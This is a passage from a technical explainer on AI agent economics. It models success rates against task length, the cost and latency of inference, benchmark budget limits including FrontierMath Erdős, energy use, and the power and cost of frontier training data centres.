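where T is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. If a task is twice as long, the success rate is squared, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Ord finds that this curve fits METR's early data about as well as the logistic curve, although he did not compare them formally.

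The model would make sense if long tasks consisted of many subtasks that all had to succeed, and agents rarely recovered from mistakes. People seem to do better than this model predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would predict about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. They may be better at correcting mistakes, but Ord notes that a mixture of strong and weak workers could produce the same pattern even if each worker had a constant failure rate.

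The Weibull model adds one number, k, that allows the failure rate to change during the task:

p = (1/2)^((t / T)^k).

With k = 1 this is Ord's model. With k below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hours is less likely to fail in the next ones. METR tested this curve, which it credits to Gus Hamilton, and found that it predicted results on unseen groups of tasks about as well as METR's own logistic curve.

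The choice makes little difference near the horizon but a large one beyond it. Each entry in the table is the expected cost of one success as a share of the human cost. The table assumes that each attempt costs 5% of what a person would charge, that checking is free, and that attempts are independent. The values of 0.6 for k and β are only examples.

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 0.6 |
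|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 times the horizon | 20% | 14% | 13% |
| 4 times the horizon | 80% | 25% | 16% |
| 8 times the horizon | 1,280% | 56% | 22% |

With a constant failure rate, this agent becomes more expensive than a person when a task is about 4.3 times as long as its horizon. A customer could avoid much of the cost by having the work checked in stages. If the longest task in the table consists of eight consecutive parts, each as long as the agent's horizon, and the agent repeats only the parts that fail, each part takes two attempts on average. The expected cost is then 10% of the human cost instead of 1,280%. But someone has to be able to tell whether each part is right after it is done, and checking also costs money.

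Retries also help less than the table suggests, because attempts are not independent. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such differences between tasks can make the overall failure rate appear to fall with length, even if the rate is constant within each task.

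### Real research work

Most METR tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that agents do much worse on the messy work of real companies and that the gap is growing. Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own in October. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. The October results suggest a 50% horizon of less than three hours, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks.

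If the longer tasks take about twice as long and the failure rate is constant, the expected success rates would be 21% in October and 5% in March. The reported rates are much higher, and a Weibull curve with a k of about 0.45 would match them. This is only weak evidence, because the task lengths are estimates and the two groups may contain different kinds of work.

If an attempt costs the same share of human pay in both groups, a success on the longer tasks cost about 77% more relative to human pay than one on the shorter tasks in March, and about 30% more in October. The disadvantage of longer tasks therefore seems to be shrinking at OpenAI, although these figures don't measure the actual cost of an attempt.

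OpenAI also reports that the median researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October, up 62% from September. This is twice the cost of a person's eight-hour day at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for NanoGPT. Total spending is rising quickly, but these figures don't show whether agents cost more relative to people, because one researcher can run many agents at once and OpenAI doesn't say how many hours of human work they replace.

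Overall, the evidence leans towards Redwood's view that newer agents are not becoming more expensive relative to people at their horizons. Ord is probably right that any given agent becomes very expensive near its limit, and the cost of failures makes this worse. To settle the dispute, METR or the AI companies would have to publish the cost of every attempt, including failures, at the prices customers actually pay. Measuring horizons at several budgets, each a fixed share of the human cost, would show whether affordable agents are falling further behind the best ones. Researchers would also have to time people on the long tasks. Running agents on each task several times and recording where each attempt failed would help to distinguish a constant failure rate from a few tasks the agents cannot do.

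## How much compute does an answer within a time limit need?

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person. A customer with a deadline also needs to know how long the agent will take, which depends on how many tokens it writes, how fast the hardware produces them and which steps have to wait for others. A tighter deadline hardly changes the amount of computation an answer needs, but the provider has to reserve more hardware for each customer, so the answer usually costs more.

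### Where the time goes

At each step, an agent sends a prompt to the model, which first processes the new text. The model can process many of these tokens at the same time, so this part is usually fast. It then writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. If the output is a request to a tool, such as a web search, the agent normally waits for the result before it takes the next step. The latency of the task is roughly the sum, over all steps, of

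waiting time + new input tokens / reading speed + output tokens / writing speed + tool time.

If some steps run side by side, only the slowest chain of dependent steps counts.

For AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects, Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated task times from token counts, typical output speeds and recorded tool times. Claude Fable 5 wrote about 139,000 tokens per task, which takes 25.5 minutes at 91 tokens per second. Tools added 3.1 minutes, for a total of about 28.5 minutes. The estimate excludes queues and prompt processing, so a customer might wait longer. Tools accounted for about 12% of the time on this benchmark, but the share would be much higher for an agent that runs long experiments or needs a person's approval.

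Suppose that on a longer task one agent writes 275,000 tokens and another writes 550,000, each in a single stream at 60 tokens per second. Writing alone would take them about 76 minutes and 2.5 hours, respectively. To finish in an hour, with seven minutes for tools, they would need speeds of about 87 and 173 tokens per second. At 60 tokens per second, either agent could write only about 190,000 tokens in the remaining 53 minutes. This speed is realistic for large models. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* gives 54 tokens per second for Astra and 52 for Opus 5, both at maximum effort.

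The formula is least accurate for long tasks, because the speeds change during the task. Liu and Li note that long histories and steps that must wait for others add time that the token bill does not reflect. The harness also affects how long a task takes. OpenAI updated its Codex harness when it launched Astra, and claims that the two together complete web tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the existing setup.

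### How many calculations?

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Many models use only some of them for any given token, and these are the active parameters. Each takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed + attention.

Attention is the part of the calculation that relates a token to the earlier text. In the standard design it takes about

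4 × layers × width × context length

In the formula for FLOP per token, the width is the number of values that represent a token inside the model, and the context length is the number of tokens the model can look back on.

A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters, 60 layers and a width of 8,000 needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, not counting attention. At that rate, a chatbot exchange of 500 tokens takes 10^14 FLOP, the same as Ostrovsky's estimate for a reply, and 275,000 tokens take 5.5 × 10^16 FLOP. Attention adds about 2% with 2,000 tokens of context and 190% with 200,000, which almost triples the compute per token.

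Newer models often limit how much of the earlier text they use for each token, so this formula can overstate the compute needed for attention. Cached text doesn't need processing again, but the model still has to use it when computing each new token. For many commercial models, the estimate is also a guess because their developers keep the number of active parameters secret.

The FLOP count alone is a poor guide to latency. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, at an assumed 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, could do the calculations for all 275,000 tokens in about two seconds if it could work on them all at once. But it has to produce them in order, and the chips must read the active parameters from memory again for each one. This reading is often the bottleneck. HotHardware's *Intel Says Memory Bandwidth Drives AI Performance More Than Compute* reports and agrees with this argument from Intel, which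 sells processors that support faster memory.

SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* puts the combined memory bandwidth of such a server at 64 terabytes per second in theory. At one byte per parameter, the imaginary model's active parameters take up 100 gigabytes, so the server can read them at most 640 times per second. This limits a single user to 640 tokens per second, although the chips could do the arithmetic for about 150,000 tokens per second.

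### Why faster service costs more

The spare arithmetic is useful if the server works for many agents at once. It reads the parameters once and calculates one token for each agent in the batch. It also has to read each agent's cache, the stored results for the text that agent has already processed. The time per token is then roughly

(size of active parameters + number of agents × size of each cache) / memory bandwidth.

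The table applies this to the imaginary model, with 10 GB of cache per agent and an assumed server price of $32 an hour.

| Agents at once | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total | Time for 550,000 tokens | Server cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 582 | 582 | 16 minutes | $15.28 |
| 10 | 320 | 3,200 | 29 minutes | $2.78 |
| 100 | 58 | 5,818 | 2.6 hours | $1.53 |

An agent that must write its 550,000 tokens within an hour, including seven minutes for tools, needs 173 tokens per second. The server can provide that speed for about 27 agents at once, at a cost of $1.90 per million tokens. Meeting the one-hour deadline costs only about 25% more per token than the cheapest service in the table, while the fastest service costs ten times as much. Real systems are slower and more expensive than this estimate, which ignores communication between chips and assumes that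 every agent uses the same active parameters. In many models, different tokens need different parameters.

SemiAnalysis likewise finds that ordinary AI chips serve many users very well at low to medium speed, but are less suited to extremely fast replies. It reports that OpenAI and other developers are evaluating specialised systems, such as those from Cerebras, for uses like live voice conversation. A provider with too few chips also loses other business when it reserves a server for a few customers who want fast replies. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve them.

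### Other ways to meet a deadline

A provider can also split the model across more chips, so that each has fewer parameters to read. But the chips must exchange results many times for every token. Suppose reading takes 1.6 milliseconds per token and these exchanges take 0.4. Doubling the number of chips halves the reading time, so the total falls from 2 milliseconds to 1.2. The model is 1.67 times as fast, but each token costs 20% more. Even with unlimited chips, it could be at most five times as fast, and in practice the exchanges would take longer as the number of chips grew.

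Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one reading of the parameters. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. It keeps the correct guesses up to the first mistake and adds one token of its own. If each guess is right with probability a, and the small model makes k guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a).

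With four guesses and an 80% chance that each is right, each pass of the large model yields 3.4 tokens on average. The model does the arithmetic for five, so about a third of its work is wasted. On a lightly used server, the extra arithmetic adds almost no time because the chips would otherwise be idle while data loads from memory. On a full server, it can reduce the capacity available to other customers.

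A smaller model generates tokens faster because the chips have less data to read, but it may need more tokens or fail more often. SemiAnalysis notes that Mythos, which needs fewer tokens than Opus, may also finish sooner.

Running attempts in parallel can save the time that retries would take. Suppose each attempt succeeds half the time, independently of the others, so three attempts have an 87.5% chance of producing at least one success. If the customer runs them one after another and stops at the first success, they pay for 1.75 attempts on average but may have to wait for all three. If all three run at once, the customer waits no longer than one attempt takes and pays for up to three. This works only if a person or program can pick out the good result.

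Several agents can also share a single task. If T_s is the time for the parts that must run in sequence and T_p the time one agent needs for everything else, then n agents take at least

T_s + T_p / n.

Suppose a task takes one agent 2.5 hours, including one hour of sequential work. Ten agents would need at least 69 minutes because they can split only the other 90 minutes of work, and no number of agents could finish in less than an hour. If the sequential work includes a 40-minute laboratory test, faster chips won't shorten the test. The ten agents may use more tokens in total than one agent would, because each has to read the background material and one has to combine the results.

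### The Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which covers more than FLOP/s because memory often limits inference. The index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once if each has 262,000 tokens in the cache and about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* on the Russian technology site iXBT. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, a much larger advantage than in peak 8-bit computing speed.

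Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to all AI chips sold so far. It is the source of the growth figure in the first section, which has a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. In mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, provided about 73% of the capacity for agents but only half of the peak computing speed. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, partly because in its model Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, has only about 2.2 times the GB300's capacity per chip.

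These are estimates of what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered only about half the predicted throughput. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) also reports that the balance between arithmetic, memory speed and memory size varies widely with the agent's task and the model's design. A chip that is eight times better at the index's workload therefore won't be eight times better at every other one.

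Other organisations measure capacity by replaying recorded work. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* reports that the company spent more than $3 million on a dataset of coding-agent traffic, with long histories, tool calls and bursts of activity from helper agents. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a similar test, which keeps adding agents to a system to find the most it can run per megawatt while each agent still gets its first token promptly and maintains a set minimum speed.

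Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports the first AgentPerf results, and NVIDIA has published its own figures for the SemiAnalysis workload. These two sources and Li's index give very different values for the GB300's advantage over the H200.

| Measure | Advantage of the GB300 |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, per chip | 8× |
| AgentPerf, agents per chip | 41× |
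| AgentPerf, agents per megawatt | 24× |
| NVIDIA, throughput per megawatt with DeepSeek V4 Pro | Up to 15× |
| NVIDIA, throughput per megawatt with Kimi K3 | Up to 80× |

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it probably leaves the older system little memory for the agents' caches. The required speed also matters. NVIDIA claims that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt at 160 tokens per second per user, while Epoch AI's figure is 2.2 times per chip. The GB300 may be able to serve very few users at that speed, which would make the ratio very large. NVIDIA's numbers are also a seller's best cases, so Epoch AI's are a safer basis for estimating worldwide capacity.

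None of these tests measures whether the agents do their work correctly. A chip with a higher index can serve more agents at once, but a customer gets a faster answer only if the provider uses some of the extra capacity for speed.

### Limits on time, money and tokens

Benchmark designers have to decide when an agent must stop. The Remote Labor Index allows up to 24 hours per project and has a separate spending limit. Artificial Analysis sets a maximum number of output tokens for each answer in its Intelligence Index. According to Liu and Li, other tests limit the number of tool calls.

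The best model can depend on the type of limit. Suppose three models can all solve a task, and that input and tools are free.

| Model | Tokens needed | Tokens per second | Price per million tokens | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 50 | $50 | 33 minutes | $5 |
| B | 200,000 | 200 | $40 | 17 minutes | $8 |
| C | 400,000 | 100 | $5 | 67 minutes | $2 |

Only A succeeds with a limit of 150,000 tokens, only B with a limit of 20 minutes, and only C with a limit of $3. A token limit favours models that write concisely, even if each token is slow or expensive. Results under a money limit depend on prices, so a discount can raise a model's score. Results under a time limit depend on the provider's hardware and how busy it is.

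Among OpenAI's models, too, the one that uses fewer tokens can cost more. On coding tasks, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored seven points higher, but cost about 15% more, at $7.09 per task. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis Benchmarks* reports that Astra's token prices were 2.5 times Sol's. A tight token limit would therefore favour Astra, while a limit of $6.50 per task would cover Sol's average cost but not Astra's.

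The AA-Briefcase results from June give a rough idea of how a time limit would affect scores. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rating of the available models but took about 23 minutes per task. GLM-5.2 took 16.3 minutes and was rated 1261, while GPT-5.5 took 11 minutes at its highest effort setting and was rated 1159. A customer who can wait 20 minutes might choose GLM-5.2, and one who can wait only 12 might choose GPT-5.5. But these are average times, so even GPT-5.5 would probably miss a 12-minute deadline on many tasks. The ratings also don't show how good its unfinished work would be. To find out, testers would have to stop the agents at several deadlines and grade their work so far.

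### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026, limits both money and time. Its 68 conjectures, all still unsolved in August, come from a website that collects problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. The models could use a tool to see how much money and time remained. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof.

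GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one in 15 hours for $218 and the other in 16 hours for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's failed attempts used up the $300 budget before reaching the 72-hour limit. Its successful runs cost roughly $15 an hour. At that rate, $300 lasts about 20 hours, and 72 hours would cost more than $1,000. Only a model that spends less than about $4 an hour would reach the time limit first. With a 12-hour limit, Astra would have solved no problems.

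OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices during the run, so the researchers mistakenly charged the agent at Sol's, which were about half as high. As a result, Astra's failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and excluded a third solution because it had cost $405. It had taken 27 hours, so it would have counted if the 72-hour limit had been the only one. The correction is imperfect because Astra might have abandoned unpromising ideas sooner if its display had shown the right amount spent. The display showed only about $160 when the true figure was $300.

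The researchers also tested Astra less systematically, with larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 problems for a total of over $220,000, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The benchmark run accounted for roughly $20,000 of that, or $10,000 per solution, so the three additional solutions cost about $67,000 each.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
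|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Most of the money went on attempts at problems that Astra never solved, including 172 completed attempts at 56 of them. Costs also varied widely for the same problem. The most expensive solution to problem 74 cost almost six times as much as the cheapest. Larger budgets and repeated attempts clearly helped on some problems, but the experiment can't show how much each contributed, because the researchers changed several things at once.

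The Lean requirement also uses up part of the budget. An OpenAI model's earlier solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because Lean's standard library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A model may therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before writing it in Lean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in one OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. A failure within $300 is therefore weak evidence that a problem is beyond AI.

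### Energy per response

Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word prompt takes 0.6 watt-hours (Wh). This includes a share of the energy spent developing the model, so each additional reply uses less than that. An average American household would have to send over 400 such messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%. Agents use substantially more energy because they process longer inputs, reason for longer and generate more text.

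Nobody has published a comparable figure for a long GDPx or AA-Briefcase task, but we can roughly estimate one for the agent that writes 275,000 tokens. If a chatbot exchange has 500 tokens and energy rises in proportion to tokens, the task uses as much energy as 550 exchanges, or 330 Wh. This ignores the agent's long input, which would raise the figure.

AgentPerf gives a lower estimate. In results reported by Forkast, the GB300 supported 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second each, or about 11 watts per agent. At that speed, 275,000 tokens take 3.8 hours and use 42 Wh. On the H200, which supported about one-twentieth as many agents per megawatt, the same work would use about 840 Wh. These figures are for a full server and exclude the energy used to develop the model. The most capable commercial models may also need more energy per token than the tested model.

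Faster service generally uses more energy per answer. In the earlier server example, cutting the number of agents from 100 to 10 reduces total output by 45%. If the server still draws the same power, each token takes about 1.8 times as much energy. Even so, electricity is a very small part of the customer's bill. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 330 Wh costs about 3 cents, while 275,000 output tokens from Astra cost $13.75 at list price.

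## How many gigawatts does training a frontier model take?

To train a frontier model, a developer runs a hundred thousand or more chips together for months. The highest power estimate in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI prepared for the American energy research organisation EPRI, is about 150 megawatts (MW), or 0.15 GW, for the data centre where xAI trained Grok 3. Newer models have probably needed more, but their developers haven't published enough to say how much. Runs of several gigawatts are forecast for about 2030.

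### From FLOP to gigawatts

To estimate the power for a training run, an analyst first works out how many racks of chips the developer needs to finish in time:

racks = training compute / (run length × utilisation × peak speed per rack).

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that goes into useful arithmetic, and large runs typically achieve 30% to 40%. With compute in FLOP, run length in seconds and speed in FLOP/s, the units cancel and leave a number of racks. The power capacity that the site needs is then

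power capacity = racks × power per rack × overhead,

where the overhead covers cooling, networks and losses in the building.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* applies this to an imaginary 10 GW cluster. Each rack holds 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, draws 132 kilowatts and can do 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, a format that stores each number in only eight binary digits. Epoch AI adds 10% for other computing equipment and multiplies the result by 1.35 for cooling and other losses, which gives 196 kilowatts per rack. Ten gigawatts can therefore supply about 51,000 racks, with a combined peak speed of roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so at 30% utilisation the cluster does

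2 × 10^22 × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^28 FLOP,

about 100 times the estimated compute of Grok 4, xAI's model of July 2025.

Estimating from the model's size gives the same answer. Epoch AI considers a hypothetical model with 4 trillion active parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six FLOP per active parameter per token, three times as many as inference, so the total is about 6 × (4 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^15) = 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP.

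The sites need 10 GW of capacity, but the run's average power would be lower. Epoch AI finds that large AI data centres typically consume 60% to 80% of their capacity. At 70%, this run would draw 7 GW on average and use 16,800 GWh in 100 days. Power draw can be 70% of capacity while chip utilisation is only 30%, because a chip waiting for data does no useful arithmetic but still draws power.

### The same run on different chips

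A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, uses 1% of the compute in Epoch AI's scenario and would need about 0.1 GW on the same racks. But developers trained the large models of early 2025 mostly on older chips, such as Nvidia's H100, and mostly in 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit and twice that in 8-bit. The chip is rated at 700 watts, but EPRI estimates that a large cluster draws about 1,500 watts per chip, because servers, networks and cooling roughly double the figure. The table shows how much power a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need under different assumptions.

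| Chips and arithmetic | Utilisation | Length | Number of chips | Power capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, 8-bit | 30% | 100 days | 39,000 | 105 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 30% | 100 days | 96,000 | 145 MW |
| H100, 16-bit | 30% | 100 days | 193,000 | 289 MW |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 120 days | 121,000 | 181 MW |

The run needs 2.8 times as much power on H100s in 16-bit as on the newer racks. The number format accounts for a factor of two, and the newer hardware for a factor of about 1.4. In practice, switching to 8-bit may save less than half the power, because lower precision can make training less effective or reduce utilisation.

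Grok 3 offers a check on the method. EPRI estimates its training compute at about 4 × 10^26 FLOP and says that xAI used at least 100,000 H100s, possibly for around 120 days. Those chips could have done the work in 16-bit arithmetic at 39% utilisation, which is within the usual range. At 1,500 watts each, they would need 150 MW. By this estimate, Grok 3 took about 20 times the training compute of GPT-4, from 2023, but only about seven times the 22 MW that GPT-4's cluster drew.

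### The forecast of 4 to 16 GW

In August 2025 EPRI and Epoch AI used this difference to forecast the power of the largest training runs. Compute had been growing by a factor of four to five per year. Chips meanwhile did more calculations per watt, and longer runs spread the work over more days, so

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in run length).

If compute grows by a factor of 4 per year, efficiency by 1.4 and run length by 1.26, power grows by a factor of 4 / (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.3, per year. That is close to the factor of 2.2 that Epoch AI measured directly.

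The forecasters assumed that through 2030, compute would grow by 3.6 to 4.9 times per year, efficiency by 33% to 52% per year, and run length by 10% to 20% per year. The 52% includes a doubling over five years from the switch to 8-bit arithmetic. Run length had been growing by at least 26% per year, but they expected that growth to slow. Many runs already last about 100 days, and at 26% per year they would reach 400 days in six years. EPRI cites an estimate that a run longer than about 15 months makes no sense, because a competitor could start later with better chips and algorithms and overtake it.

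Combining many random draws from the three ranges of growth rates gave a median growth in power of 2.6 times per year, with the middle 80% of results between 2.2 and 2.9. Over five years, those two rates compound to 52-fold and 205-fold increases. The trend line was at about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025, so the forecast for 2030 is 4 to 16 GW. Starting instead from Grok 3's 150 MW, which was well above the trend line, would give 8 to 31 GW, but a single unusually large run is a poor starting point for a trend.

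The 80% interval of 4 to 16 GW for 2030 describes uncertainty about the growth rates if scaling continues. It does not give the probability that a run of that size will happen, because the simulation did not account for developers running out of money, customers or electricity. Epoch AI says it is not certain that power can grow that much by then, especially at the upper end. The three trends may also depend on each other. If developers don't want longer runs, they may accept slower growth in compute instead of building larger clusters, and power would then grow more slowly than in the simulation.

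A separate dataset of large AI supercomputers points to a lower figure. The power of the leading machines in it grew by a factor of 1.95 per year, which would take 80 MW to only 2.3 GW in 2030. However, the white paper put the AI industry's worldwide power capacity at 10 GW in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a later estimate of about 30 GW for the end of that year. The industry was therefore probably larger than the forecasters thought, though this doesn't show that its largest training runs were.

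### The largest data centres in late 2026

Epoch AI also tracks individual data centres, using satellite images, permits and company statements. When it doesn't know the number of chips, it often estimates the power from the visible cooling equipment. It reports IT power, which is the capacity for computing equipment alone. The whole facility needs 20% to 50% more. It expresses computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the site's speed. The table gives the five largest sites as of late November 2026. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

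| Data centre | Owner of the chips | IT power | H100 equivalents | H100 equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,209 |

On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. The top two are close, and about 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order could easily be wrong.

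Colossus 2, in Memphis, shows how fast a company can build when it doesn't wait for grid power. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, began clearing the land in February 2025, had 239 MW in operation by October, and reached 946 MW in June 2026. It installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval there faster.

Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has grown 2.3-fold per year, doubling every ten months. This rate is near the lower end of the forecast for training runs. Epoch AI found in June that the record for computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold per year, doubling every seven months. The ratio of these growth rates suggests that computing capacity per megawatt at the largest sites rose by roughly 40% per year, about as fast as the efficiency of leading AI chips.

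The forecast implies that training runs will grow from 80 MW at the beginning of 2025 to about 0.4 to 0.7 GW at the beginning of 2027. All five sites in the table are large enough for a run at the lower end of that range, which makes the forecast plausible for now, although a large site is only weak evidence of a large run.

### From announcements to a training run

Announced capacity is the easiest figure to find and the least reliable. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 data centre projects of over 100 MW that companies have announced since early 2021. OpenAI's Stargate programme was on course for more than 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was operating in April 2026. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that frontier training would need 5 GW clusters by 2027, spread over several sites. That is about four times the IT power of the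 largest single site in November 2026.

Some apparent shortfalls are only differences in definition. Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, has long had a planned capacity of 1.2 GW, while Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 824 MW, both now and at completion. For companies other than the largest cloud providers, Epoch AI usually assumes that the whole facility needs 1.4 times its IT power, which would bring the total to 1.15 GW.

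Operating capacity doesn't show how much power one training run draws either. Meta announced Prometheus, its cluster in New Albany, Ohio, as a 1 GW project. Exame (2026) reports that the first phase is complete and that Meta used it to train Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. The cluster has hundreds of thousands of chips so far, and Meta plans to expand it to about a million. Meta has not said how many chips it used to train Muse Wonder, or for how long.

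As a rough upper limit, all 770,000 H100 equivalents working in 8-bit arithmetic for 100 days at 30% utilisation would have done about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the estimate for Grok 4. The real figure is probably much lower, because Meta was still building the site during much of this time and may have used only part of it. Prometheus has also grown more slowly than Epoch AI projected in June, when it forecast a million H100 equivalents by October.

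Many sites also have several users. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of coding software, all use Colossus 2. A company can use the same chips for experiments one month and for customers' requests the next. EPRI notes that training clusters are too expensive to leave idle between runs.

This helps explain why the largest sites have passed 1 GW while the published record for a training run has hardly moved. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts the record from Epoch AI's database of models. In August 2026 the record was still described only as "over one hundred megawatts". The database can't include runs that outsiders can't estimate, so the true record may well be several times higher.

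### Can a developer spread a run over several sites?

The power at a single site does not have to limit a training run, because a developer can connect several data centres. Google trained its Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and NVIDIA has tested training a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Meta's network for Prometheus links different buildings and regions.

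For its 10 GW scenario, Epoch AI picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and imagined a data centre beside each one. A 4,800 km ring of fibre-optic cable connects the data centres. Each site has a copy of the model and uses its own share of each batch of training data to calculate how the parameters should change. The sites then combine their results and all make the same update before the next batch.

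This works only if the exchanges are fast enough. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run has about 1.8 million updates, so each batch can take 4.8 seconds if the run is to finish in 100 days. The model has 72 trillion parameters in total, at 16 bits each, so every exchange involves more than a million gigabits. A connection of 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, would send this in about 190 milliseconds. The signal needs another 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. Even if the chips sat idle during the exchanges, this would take less than 5% of the time and extend the run by at most five days.

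Epoch AI puts the cost of this network at about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The scenario is also a demanding one, because it assumes that all the compute goes into learning from a fixed body of data. In practice, developers would use much of it to have the model generate text and attempt tasks, which is easier to divide among sites. But a network across several states would have more points of failure and need separate permits for each site. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can, and to combine sites mainly for clusters of over 10 GW. Nobody has yet tried training across sites at anything like this scale.

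### What does a gigawatt cost?

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion when it had 946 MW of IT power, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. The figures in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* imply almost the same cost per gigawatt at Abilene, which has Nvidia chips, at Amazon's New Carlisle and at Huawei's Horinger site in China. The chips at these sites differ greatly in price and performance, so Epoch AI probably calculates the cost from the power at a fixed rate, which means the similar figures do not independently confirm the cost per gigawatt.

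Older estimates are similar or somewhat lower. EPRI calculated in 2025 that $371 billion would buy about 10 GW, or $37 billion per gigawatt, with half of it spent on chips. In the 10 GW scenario, the racks cost about $150 billion and the buildings $90 billion. That is $24 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, or about $32 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the fairer comparison with Colossus 2.

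Electricity costs much less than the hardware and buildings. A site with 1 GW of IT power might need 1.3 GW for the whole facility. If it runs at 70% of capacity, it uses about 8,000 GWh per year. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the low end of average US prices in a chart by Ostrovsky, this costs $1.2 billion per year, and large customers often pay less. If the company writes off the $38 billion cost of the hardware and buildings over five years, that is $7.6 billion per year, more than six times the cost of electricity.

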